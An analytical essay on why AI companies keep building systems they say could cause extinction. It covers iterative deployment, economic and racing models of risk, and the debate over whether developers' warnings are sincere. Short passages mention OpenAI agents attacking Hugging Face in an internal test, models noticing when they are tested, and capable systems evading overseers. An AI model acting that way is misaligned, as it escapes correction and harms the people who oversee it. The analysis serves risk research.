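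An experiment in *When AI builds itself* gives the argument some support. Anthropic set Claude agents to work on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, a problem similar to the one people will face if they have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The experiment suggests that capable models can do useful safety work and that a method that succeeds on a smaller scale may be less reliable on a larger one. Anthropic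 reported the results itself and has an interest in both conclusions.

But the four grounds don't apply equally to all safety research. Anthropic says it studies dangerous tendencies such as deception by training them into small models, and that it does not plan to do this with models capable of serious harm. Its early successes in interpretability, the attempt to understand a model's internal computations, also came from small language models. In 2026, outside researchers can download the weights of many capable models and retrain them, although these models tend to trail the best ones. Evaluators also now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI. So a safety researcher who needs a frontier model may not need to start a company that develops one, though someone still has to build the model.

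Amodei's description of current models as an "almost endless gold mine" of insight supports the claim that safety researchers need capable systems, but it also suggests that they don't need stronger ones yet, since they still have so much to learn from the models they have. The best answer, from the first of Anthropic's four grounds, is that some problems may not appear at all in today's models. That is a reason to build stronger models eventually, after researchers have learned what they can from the existing ones, and it fits Amodei's call to slow down better than it fits the pace of releases in 2026.

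None of the four reasons requires selling a model to the public, as Anthropic showed with its first Claude. Developers go from research to release mostly for the money from customers, which pays for training the next model. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that training the largest systems still cost far less than big scientific projects such as the Hubble Space Telescope. Governments paid for those projects, and at that price they could have paid for frontier safety research too. That research would cost far more today, and a public laboratory would face some of the same questions about speeding up the race.

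Safety research can make models more commercially valuable. OpenAI cites the step from the first GPT-3 to ChatGPT as an early example of more aligned models. That step relied partly on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers they prefer. The technique also helped make ChatGPT good enough to start the chatbot race. Anthropic acknowledges that people in the field argue about whether this work was "really" safety research, but believes it was.

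OpenAI argues that safety and capabilities shouldn't be treated as separate, because its best safety work has come from working with its most capable models. It adds that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress has to increase, which is the right standard if one accepts the argument. OpenAI doesn't explain how to measure this ratio, but NDTV reports that its chief scientist said models are improving faster than people's ability to control them. If he is right, working on frontier models has so far not been enough to meet OpenAI's standard.

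### Gradual release lets society adapt

OpenAI releases a system, watches how people use and misuse it, and applies the lessons to the next one, an approach it calls iterative deployment. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, it says that doing this with less powerful systems reduces the number of situations in which people have only "one shot to get it right". It says this also gives governments and the public time to experience each system, adapt the economy and write regulation while the stakes are fairly low.

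Learning to make AI safer by deploying it works only if progress is continuous, so that each system is only somewhat more capable than the last. The faults of one system also have to resemble those of its successors, or the lessons won't carry over. People must be able to recover from whatever goes wrong, and society has to adapt before the next system arrives. OpenAI states the first premise in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company used to imagine AGI as a sudden jump, but now sees it as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If progress is continuous in this way, it says, deployment "aids rather than opposes safety".

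An OpenAI post gives the company's caution over GPT-2 in 2019 as an example of the older view. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused it of rewriting the history of GPT-2 "in a concerning way". The dispute matters because critics of caution often cite GPT-2 as a false alarm. OpenAI's staged release looks more like iterative deployment with a careful start. The company appears to have revised the post since. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* quotes a version that calls such caution "disproportionate" to the apparent power of current systems. The version on OpenAI's site uses "outsized" instead, and adds that the company only "initially" withheld the model. In his principles, Altman calls the worry about GPT-2 misplaced but credits it with leading OpenAI to discover iterative deployment.

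OpenAI accepts that the possible harms from AI include an "irrecoverable loss of human thriving". If the first serious mistake causes such a loss, nobody will apply what it taught to the next model. NDTV's commentary compares the approach of learning from mistakes to getting as close as possible to a cliff edge to see what the jump looks like.

Gradual release helps only if safety improves faster than the danger grows. Suppose, as an invented example, that a company releases ten models and each has a 1% chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe. The total risk is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. If the lessons from each release halve the risk of the next, the total is only about 2%. But the models also become more capable, and if that doubles the danger of each new model while the lessons halve it, the total is 9.6% again.

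Danger can also rise suddenly even when capability improves gradually. A system slightly too weak to evade its overseers causes a minor incident, while a slightly stronger one may succeed and be impossible to bring back under control. Anthropic warns in *Core views on AI safety* that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist, and concludes that developers should assume they may be in a pessimistic scenario unless they have sufficient evidence that they are not. A long series of harmless releases is only weak evidence that they are not, particularly now that models can often tell when someone is testing them.

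OpenAI can point to the events of 2026 as partial support for its view. Its agents' attack on Hugging Face did little damage, and OpenAI tightened its controls afterwards, which is how iterative learning should work. However, the attack happened during an internal test, not while a customer was using the agents. Public release teaches developers about misuse, jailbreaks and effects on work, but most of what they learned about loss of control in 2026 came from internal tests and training, which they could have run without releasing anything.

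The case for gradual deployment is weakest in practice on giving society time to adapt. Altman writes that society and technology develop together and that this "requires time". Small steps in capability don't provide that time if they arrive every few weeks, because a legislature takes months or years to pass a law. The public also can't adapt to models that a company uses only internally. In 2023 OpenAI said that slower progress would be easier to make safe, and that it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the downsides, such as accelerating an unsafe race, came to outweigh the upsides. It has since withheld a model that failed its tests, but it has not said what evidence would convince it that its releases were accelerating such a race.

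## Models of weighing benefit against extinction and of racing

Economists have tried to calculate how large a risk of extinction the benefits of AI could justify, and other researchers have modelled competition between AI developers. Both kinds of model assume that developers are rational in the narrow sense that they choose the action with the highest expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The models show which beliefs and values would make it reasonable for someone to build AI while expecting that it might end in catastrophe, but not whether real developers hold those beliefs and values.

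### Faster growth against a chance of extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Jones imagines an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year, five times the usual American rate, but brings a 1% chance of human extinction each year people use it. He says he made up the 1%. He asks how long people should keep the AI running.

His answer depends on the ratio of the value of a year of life to a person's yearly consumption. For the average American, he values a year of life at about $250,000 and puts yearly consumption at about $40,000, a ratio of roughly 6. Another year with the AI brings 10% more consumption and a 1% chance of extinction, so it is worth having as long as the ratio is below 10 (10% ÷ 1%). The ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money, and they should stop using the AI when it reaches 10.

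How soon that happens depends on risk aversion, which economists measure with a number, gamma (γ). The higher it is, the faster extra consumption loses its value. At γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, however rich a person is. People should then run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a 33% total chance of extinction. At γ = 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with 57% more consumption and a total risk of 4%. If the risk from AI is 2% a year instead of 1%, the limit falls from 10 to 5. The ratio is already above that, so people should never switch the AI on, even at γ = 1.

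In a second model, Jones assumes the whole risk of extinction comes at the moment people adopt the AI, and compares adoption with ordinary growth of 2% a year. The table shows the largest chance of extinction that would be worth accepting.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
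| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

At γ = 2, infinite wealth would justify an extinction risk of only 7.1% because well-being has a ceiling, and with Jones's figures the average American has already reached six-sevenths of it. Infinite wealth can add only the last seventh, or 14% of the maximum. Ordinary growth would eventually supply about half of that, which leaves 7%. At γ = 1 there is no ceiling, and any risk short of certain extinction would be worth taking for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing, and much of economics assumes a γ above 1.

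### Longer lives

Longer lives raise the acceptable risk of extinction more than any amount of money does. In the last two columns of the table, the AI also halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Extra years don't lose value the way extra consumption does, because they are what extinction would take away. Jones discounts the future at an effective 1% a year, so a death rate of 1% leaves the equivalent of 50 years ahead (1 ÷ 0.02), and a death rate of 0.5% leaves about 67 (1 ÷ 0.015). A 25% chance of losing those 67 years still leaves an expected 50, so longer lives alone justify a risk of up to 25%.

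By Jones's figures, a developer with γ = 2 who puts the chance of extinction at 10% should refuse to build an AI that makes everybody infinitely rich, but should build one that also doubles their lifespans. Dario Amodei's hope of curing most diseases is therefore a better justification for a 10% risk than OpenAI's promise of abundance, but only if the cures require AI that carries that risk.

Jones compares adopting the AI with never adopting it, but acknowledges that it may be best to wait while safety research lowers the risk. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* (Houlden, 2024) adds the option of a pause to his model. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code behind the results on pausing, and said that after correction, pausing was worthwhile in some cases where the original results had not shown it to be.

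### When to launch

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, rests his case for building mostly on longer lives. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who has to decide whether and when to have a dangerous operation. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. With superintelligence, he assumes, medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launching the AI kills everyone, launching now gives people more expected years than never launching when

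(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below 97%. The limit is so high because of the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom then asks how long people should wait while safety research reduces the risk. His formula for the best delay, in years, is

t = (1/r) × ln[ p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

where p is the risk today, r is the rate at which it falls, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months. A year's wait removes about 2 percentage points of risk. But 2.5% of people (one in 40) die during that year, and four-fifths of them would have survived a launch, so the wait also costs about 2 points. If the risk starts at 5%, people should launch at once, and if it starts at 50% they should wait more than nine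 years.

The 2.5% death rate is too high for short delays. Bostrom says that 170,000 people die every day, which is 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of eight billion. His model has three times as many deaths because it spreads a life expectancy of 40 years evenly over everyone, whereas most people die old. If his formula used a death rate of 0.8%, the best delay in the 20% case would be about eleven years instead of eight months. People now alive would die at a higher rate as they aged, which would shorten the delay a little. A reader could therefore accept Bostrom's values and other assumptions and still want a much longer delay than he recommends.

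Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of AGI, because they can then test the system itself. He therefore favours reaching that point quickly and pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. A company that is ahead could pause until a rival catches up, which he finds relatively attractive because the pause would end by itself. With today's narrow leads, such a pause would be short.

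### People who are not yet born

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today. In a note above the forum copy, he says he had planned to analyse the timing from the standpoint of future generations too, but left that for later work that may never happen.

Counting future people greatly lowers the reduction in extinction risk needed to justify a delay. Suppose, conservatively, that 80 billion people will be born if humanity survives, ten times as many as are alive now. Delaying superintelligence by a year loses at most 62 million present lives, on the generous assumption that superintelligence would have saved everyone who dies that year. Each percentage point of extinction risk is an expected loss of 80 million present lives, so for the living alone, the delay saves more lives than it loses if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.8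 points. If future lives count equally, each point is an expected loss of 880 million lives, and a reduction of about 0.07 points is enough. Bostrom argued similarly in 2003 that even very long delays could be best for humanity as a whole if they reduced existential risk.

Jones counts future generations, and he found that giving them more weight can either lower or raise the acceptable risk. For an AI that made consumption infinite, at γ = 2, discounting the future less lowered the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. When the AI also halved the death rate, discounting the future less raised the acceptable risk from 30.4% to 91.2%, because every later generation would live longer too. But that comparison is between launching now and never launching. If people could launch a safer AI fifty years later, nearly all future generations would still get the longer lives, so their interests are a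 reason to wait.

Some readers have treated Bostrom's paper as a case for developing AI quickly. Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder, gave his summary in *Import AI 445* (2026) the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it". In *Full Speed Ahead*, the mathematician Haggstrom also thinks the paper argues for accelerating AI, and he calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

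### Who bears the risk

Jones and Bostrom ask what would be best for people in general, but a company's managers decide whether to launch. Extinction risk is an extreme externality, because the managers bear only a tiny share of the cost. Jones values an American life at around $10 million. At that value, a release that raised the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points would impose an expected cost of $1,000 on each American ($10 million × 0.0001), or about $340 billion nationwide. The chief executive who approved it would bear $1,000 of that. Even if she valued her own life at a hundred times that much, her share would be $100,000, and she could easily earn more than that from a successful model.

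The law usually narrows such gaps by making companies pay for the harm they cause. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) explains why this may not work for AI. A company can't pay more than it owns, so it has little financial reason to prevent damage beyond that amount. Future generations can't sue or stop buying the product, and after an extinction nobody could.

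In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent. Binder also found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept larger risks than humanity should, and warned that spreading safety techniques might therefore not always make the world safer. If a technique halved the danger, a selfish developer could decide to launch a system she would otherwise have held back.

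### More rivals and more information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams that each want to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned ability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its ability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

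A third quantity, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, measures how much a team minds losing. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who builds the AI, and at 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses the safety level that is best for itself, given what the others do.

The table gives the chance of disaster under their formulas when the gap between the best and worst possible ability is worth twice as much as skipping every precaution.

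| What the teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability, including their own | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only their own ability | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% | 45% |

More teams make disaster more likely here because each has a smaller chance of winning if it takes precautions, so it has less to lose by taking risks. The exception is when teams know only their own ability and ability matters much more than precautions. Extra teams then reduce the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

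More surprisingly, disaster is least likely when the teams know nothing. A team that can see a rival close behind knows it must cut precautions to stay ahead, whereas a team that knows nothing can't tell whether a cut would change the result, though the cut would certainly make its own AI more dangerous. Frontier developers are closer to the bottom row of the table, because anyone can compare their released models on public tests.

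Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, want companies to be more open with each other about whether they are keeping their promises on safety. Armstrong and colleagues consider what teams know about ability, so the two arguments conflict less than they seem to. Outside evaluators could in principle report on a company's precautions without telling its rivals how capable its next model is.

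The numbers in the table are not forecasts, because they depend on simplified assumptions. The model assumes that each team chooses its level of safety only once, that a team with an enmity of 1 considers a disaster no worse than coming second, and that teams cannot make agreements.

### A game with two companies

A smaller game makes it easier to see when companies would keep an agreement. In this example, which uses invented numbers, two companies each choose to be careful or fast. Winning is worth 100 points, losing 20 and catastrophe 0. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of winning, but a fast company beats a careful one 90% of the time. The risk of catastrophe is 5% if both are careful, 15% if one is fast and 20% if both are fast.

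If both are careful, each has a 95% chance of getting through without a catastrophe, and then expects the average of 100 and 20:

0.95 × 60 = 57

If only one company is fast, it expects 0.85 × (0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 20) = 78.2, and the careful company expects 0.85 × (0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 20) = 23.8. If both are fast, each expects 0.80 × 60 = 48.

| Your choice | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
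| Careful | 57 | 23.8 |
| Fast | 78.2 | 48 |

Each company does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and get 48 when they could have had 57. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it can happen even when neither company is reckless or mistaken about the danger. Askell and colleagues point out that a company could even go ahead with a system it thinks is worse than no AI at all, if it expects a rival's system to be worse still.

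Someone who fears extinction would not score it only 20 points below second place, however. Let catastrophe cost C points, so that each payoff falls by the risk multiplied by C. A company whose rival is careful will also be careful if

57 − 0.05C > 78.2 − 0.15C

which is true when C is above 212. A company whose rival is fast will still be careful if

23.8 − 0.15C > 48 − 0.20C

which is true when C is above 484. Beyond that point, care is best whatever the rival does.

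Winning is 80 points better than losing. At C = 484, catastrophe is 504 points worse than losing, a gap just over six times as large. Most people would probably put an even larger gap between losing and their own death, let alone everyone's. A developer who believed these probabilities and weighed catastrophe as most people do would therefore slow down even if no one else did.

Worried developers who race anyway may think their own speed adds much less danger. Suppose the risk is 5% if both are careful, 6% if one is fast and 6.5% if both are. The two thresholds then rise from 212 and 484 to about 2,900 and 6,000. A person's p(doom) doesn't show how much danger she thinks her own speed adds. She can put the total risk at 50% and still race because she thinks her company's speed hardly affects it. She may also regard a rival's victory as a disaster in itself, as some Americans regard a Chinese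 victory.

### What a verified agreement would have to do

Between 212 and 484, each company wants to be careful if the other is, and fast if the other is fast. What it does depends on trust. Askell and colleagues calculate how much trust is enough by comparing the expected value of cooperating with that of not cooperating. In this game, a company should be careful if it thinks the probability that its rival will be careful is above

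(24.2 − 0.05C) / (3 + 0.05C)

At C = 300 this is 51%, and at C = 400 it is 18%. The worse a company thinks catastrophe would be, the less trust it needs. In this range an agreement needs inspection but no punishment, because a company that knows its rival is being careful has no reason to cheat.

When C is below 212, inspection deters cheating only if getting caught has consequences. At C = 0, a company that cheats on a careful rival gains 21.2 points (78.2 − 57), so the expected penalty would have to be larger than that. Without a penalty, early detection could still deter cheating, but detection after the race is over would not. If inspectors expose the cheating in time for the rival to speed up as well, the cheater ends up with 48 points instead of 78.2. Cheating then leaves the company worse off if inspectors catch it early more than about 70% of the time, because 78.2 − 0.7 × 30.2 is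 about 57.

Anthropic's statement that it expects to slow down if its rivals verifiably do the same fits a company with C between 212 and 484. A company with C above 484 would slow down without waiting for its rivals. But companies that care little about catastrophe would also welcome a binding agreement, since at C = 0 each would get 57 instead of 48. Support for verified limits is therefore weak evidence of how much a company fears extinction.

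The companies play this game only once, which may make cooperation look harder than it is. Askell and colleagues note that rivals who interact repeatedly can start with small commitments, build trust and retaliate against those who cheat. They add that very rapid progress would make the situation more like a single round. If recursive self-improvement let one company pull far ahead within weeks, its rivals would have no later chance to retaliate, so agreements are probably easier to reach before that happens.

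### What the models leave out

Both companies in the game agree about the risks and how bad a catastrophe would be. Suppose instead that one puts C at 400 and the other at 0. The unworried company races regardless. The worried company then expects −36.2 points from being careful and −32 from racing, so it races too, although it would have been careful against an equally worried rival. The least worried developer also tends to launch first, and if all the developers' estimates are honest guesses, its own may well be too low.

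Trust is harder to sustain in a larger group. If a company has four rivals, and each independently has an 85% chance of keeping an agreement, the chance that all four keep it is only about 52%. The advantage of coming first may also be smaller than the game assumes. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that companies that enter a market later often do better than the first, because they can learn from its mistakes, and that the AI race may have no finish line. If coming second were worth 80 points instead of 20, racing would be much less tempting.

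**Governments.** Governments can change the payoffs of racing. Askell and colleagues think drug companies don't race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and customers make unsafe products expensive. Fines or licence requirements could make unsafe AI expensive too, but companies can often move to another country, and governments may compete to attract them or want their own companies to win. Bostrom suggests that the US and China could agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centres are idle. He warns that some parties might cheat or accuse each other of cheating.

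**Executives' private gains.** The 100 points for winning have to represent what winning is worth to the people who decide, because a company itself doesn't value anything. If money, power and fame make winning worth 300 to the chief executive, mutual care is stable only when C is above 792. Bostrom mentions profit and glory as reasons to want AI sooner but leaves them out of his calculations.

Jones points out that rich people should be less willing than poor people to gamble their lives for higher living standards, because extra consumption adds little to a life that is already comfortable. The people who run frontier developers are among the richest people, so if they cared only about their own consumption, they should be more cautious than almost anyone. The desire for money therefore explains less of their willingness to take the risk than critics often assume. The appeal of power, a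 place in history or a much longer life may not diminish so quickly.

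## Doubts about sincerity, and psychological explanations

Economic models of racing assume that developers believe the probabilities they state. Many critics doubt this, or think the belief matters less than what a company gains when its staff talk about extinction. The suspicion dates back to at least 2023, when Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called a lot of the talk "more rhetoric than grounded analysis" in the institute's *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence*. Jacob Coxon evidently expected the same reaction when he resigned, because he wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt".

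### Advertising, favourable rules and distraction

Warning that AI could cause human extinction advertises the technology's power. Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a product that could end the species. Admitting a danger also makes a seller seem honest. The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* cites research going back to the 1940s which found that educated or sceptical audiences trust an argument more when the speaker concedes its weaknesses.

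Lee Vinsel, who studies technology at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". He was thinking mainly of outside critics who took companies' boasts at face value and turned them into warnings. In *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026), Richard Seymour applies the word to the developers' own warnings. He adds that the danger justifies the work, since people who think AI could kill everyone can present themselves as the conscientious developers who have to build it before careless ones do.

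Fear can also lead to rules that favour large companies. Suppose a licence to train powerful models costs $10 million a year in audits and legal fees. That is 0.05% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, and 20% for a start-up that takes in $50 million. In May 2023 Sam Altman proposed to a US Senate committee that a new agency license the most capable models. OpenAI could have afforded such a licence more easily than most of its potential rivals. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit.

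Timnit Gebru, who left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of language models, thinks talk of superintelligence attracts investors and journalists and hides what AI is already doing to people. Her examples in MDZ's *Por qué el discurso apocalíptico de la IA* are biased algorithms and misinformation. In a CNN interview summarised in Fakti.bg's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*, she added opaque decisions and the concentration of power in a few companies. Lennard (2026) makes the same complaint in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, citing data centres and military AI.

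Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* quotes Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, who objects to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". It also describes a BBC interview in which Geoffrey Hinton called Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% "not unreasonable" and the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god." If journalists assume that the people who build AI know best what it will do, only those people seem qualified to judge or manage the danger, which benefits their companies even if they are being honest.

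### Sincere and wrong

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for criticizing AI hype, suggest in AI as Normal Technology's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* that the warnings are "sincere but simply wrong". They think both sides overlook this simpler possibility.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* was published in 2024 and republished in September 2026. It argues that people have no past cases of extinction by AI to count and no theory from which to calculate the odds, as astronomers have for an asteroid impact. It concludes that forecasters have no "special knowledge, evidence, or models" that would make their hunches better than anyone else's.

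A forecaster's good record in other subjects is also little evidence that their estimates for rare events are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who also knows it but never gives a probability below 1%. The second would give a one-in-a-million event a probability ten thousand times too high. But such events are so rare that, with a common scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first forecaster was better.

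Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues that claims about the odds of extinction are unscientific because nobody can confirm or refute them. Her comments to the Guardian appear in Moskovsky Komsomolets' *Эксперты оценили способность ИИ действительно уничтожить человечество* (2026). Hinton, who gives such odds himself, told CNN that anybody who does so is "really just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

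These objections concern accuracy, not honesty. Narayanan and Kapoor say they don't accuse forecasters of intending to mislead (*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, AI as Normal Technology). A lack of evidence also undermines confident low estimates of the risk, so it doesn't show that developers who continue are right to feel safe.

They think claiming a high p(doom) has become a way for people in AI safety to show commitment to the cause, which does bear on sincerity. Someone who says 30% because her friends do isn't exactly lying, but she may never have considered what she would do differently if the figure were 3%.

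An exaggerated warning is poor evidence of bad faith, because informed sceptics disagree about which warnings are exaggerated. Dario Amodei warned that the whole internet was vulnerable to a swarm of agents. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the industry, told the Guardian that this was absurd. Narayanan and Kapoor found Amodei's wording somewhat hyperbolic but did not think the scenario was obviously impossible, and they criticised security researchers for not studying it.

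### Evidence that marketing explains badly

Some developers were worried before they had anything to sell. Shane Legg discussed the possible dangers of superintelligent machines in his doctoral thesis in 2008, two years before he co-founded DeepMind. Altman called superhuman AI the greatest threat to humanity in early 2015, and OpenAI didn't sell access to a language model until 2020. His early warnings therefore can't have been advertising to customers, but they could have helped with fundraising, since a laboratory with no customers still has to attract donors and staff. Seymour points out that when Elon Musk was backing OpenAI, he was already saying that AI could kill everyone, whereas climate change would not. Legg's thesis is better evidence of sincerity because he had no company to raise money for.

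Private emails are more informative than public warnings because they weren't written for investors or voters. Several became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, including Altman's May 2015 email to Musk about building AI before Google does. In it, Altman also suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world, and said they would "aggressively support all regulation". This matches his public statements at the time. If the danger had been only a story for outsiders, he would have had little reason to repeat it to a prospective partner.

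Other emails show that the founders often feared a rival. In early 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if DeepMind won. In September 2017 Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, also founders of OpenAI, told Musk they wanted to avoid an "AGI dictatorship" and worried that he might become the dictator. Both messages are evidence that the founders sincerely feared powerful AI in the wrong hands, but weaker evidence that they expected AI to kill everyone.

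An email from January 2016 suggests that OpenAI's public explanations weren't always complete. OpenAI had told the public that its openness would benefit the world. Sutskever wrote to his co-founders that sharing everything could help someone unscrupulous to build an unsafe AI, and that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to succeeding. For the moment, he wrote, openness was the right strategy for "recruitment purposes". So he took the danger seriously in private, but he also saw openness as a way to attract staff. The public has seen only a small selection of the founders' emails, mostly ones that Musk or OpenAI thought would help in court.

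Some employees have also been willing to lose money. Coxon gave up his unvested Anthropic shares. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them. Speaking out can also bring rewards, and Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* mentions podcast appearances, book deals and jobs at campaign groups. But few people would count on these to replace shares in a company about to go public. In any case, forfeited pay is evidence about the sincerity of the people who left, not of the executives who stayed.

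Big Technology also argues that the warnings would be terrible marketing, since they encourage politicians to hold hearings and pause data centres just when the companies need to grow. It expected that the warnings might also hurt the companies' share sales. Two months after Coxon's posts, Anthropic sold about $81 billion of stock. Nobody knows how much the shares would have sold for without the warnings, but investors still bought them, so the argument that the warnings are bad for business looks weaker than it did in September.

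Serazio's own research supports the advertising charge less than his essay does. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. If companies thought that warnings of extinction helped sell subscriptions, one would expect some trace of them in their advertisements. The charge is more plausible if the warnings are aimed at investors, who might pay more for shares in a company whose technology could transform the world.

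### Lobbying and the capture charge

The companies' lobbying is the best evidence for the sceptics. In 2022 OpenAI told European officials that the planned AI Act should not treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as inherently high-risk, according to documents that journalists obtained in 2023. In 2024 it opposed a California bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophes and would have let the state sue them. In May 2025, two years after proposing a licensing agency, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead.

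Anthropic's record is more mixed. It asked for changes to SB 1047, including much narrower powers for the state to act before harm occurred. After the legislature amended the bill, Amodei wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* reports that Anthropic refused to give Britain's AI Security Institute its Mythos 5.1 model to test before release. The article also says that Altman, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg took part in a 2026 meeting in North Carolina at which the US government urged other countries to take a hands-off approach to AI. It quotes Reuters' judgement that the biggest AI companies want less regulation around the world, or a chance to shape the rules.

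SB 1047 was aimed at the kind of catastrophe OpenAI's leaders had warned about, but OpenAI opposed it, saying it preferred national rules to state ones. A company that truly feared its own product could still oppose a badly drafted law. Altman had written privately in 2015 of supporting all regulation, but at that time there was none to comply with. By 2024, regulation would have cost OpenAI money, and Altman had investors to answer to.

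OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 also counts against regulatory capture as an explanation. The bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it would have left most start-ups alone and burdened the leading companies. A company trying to use safety rules against small rivals would not have chosen this bill, though it might have supported one with a much lower threshold. OpenAI's opposition suggests that it cared more about the freedom to build than about protection from competitors.

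Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* mentions another commercial theory, in which calls to slow down come from a wish to cut the enormous spending on a race nobody can win. If warnings of danger can be explained as attempts to sell AI faster, to obtain regulation or to spend less, almost any behaviour fits some commercial motive. Critics need to say in advance which motive they mean and what would count against it. A useful test would be whether a company supports a law that would cost it more than it would cost its rivals.

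The distraction charge can also be partly tested, and the evidence is mixed. In three experiments, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) showed news headlines about AI to 10,800 people in the US and Britain. Headlines about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. However, newspapers and legislatures have limited time and may behave differently from individual readers. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that the agents' attacks in the summer of 2026 received only a fraction of the coverage that Coxon's resignation did, although the attacks were real and extinction is a forecast.

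### How a sincere warning can also sell

Serazio says that alarm and advertising are "not mutually exclusive", and that the warnings are part of the sales pitch whether or not anyone intends them to be. Seymour also accepts that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say. A surgeon who warns a patient that an operation is dangerous may be telling the truth and also impressing the patient with her skill.

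Investors can produce this combination without anyone planning it. Suppose a hundred founders hold different beliefs about AI, and ten of them sincerely think it will soon be powerful enough to transform or destroy the world. An investor looking for enormous returns will prefer those ten to founders who expect AI to be a useful office tool. After a few rounds of funding, the people running the largest companies will tend to hold beliefs that attract capital, even though none of them had to adopt a belief for money. Prospect suggests that sales pitches can also shape beliefs, since the industry has promoted the myth of its own genius so successfully that it now seems to believe it.

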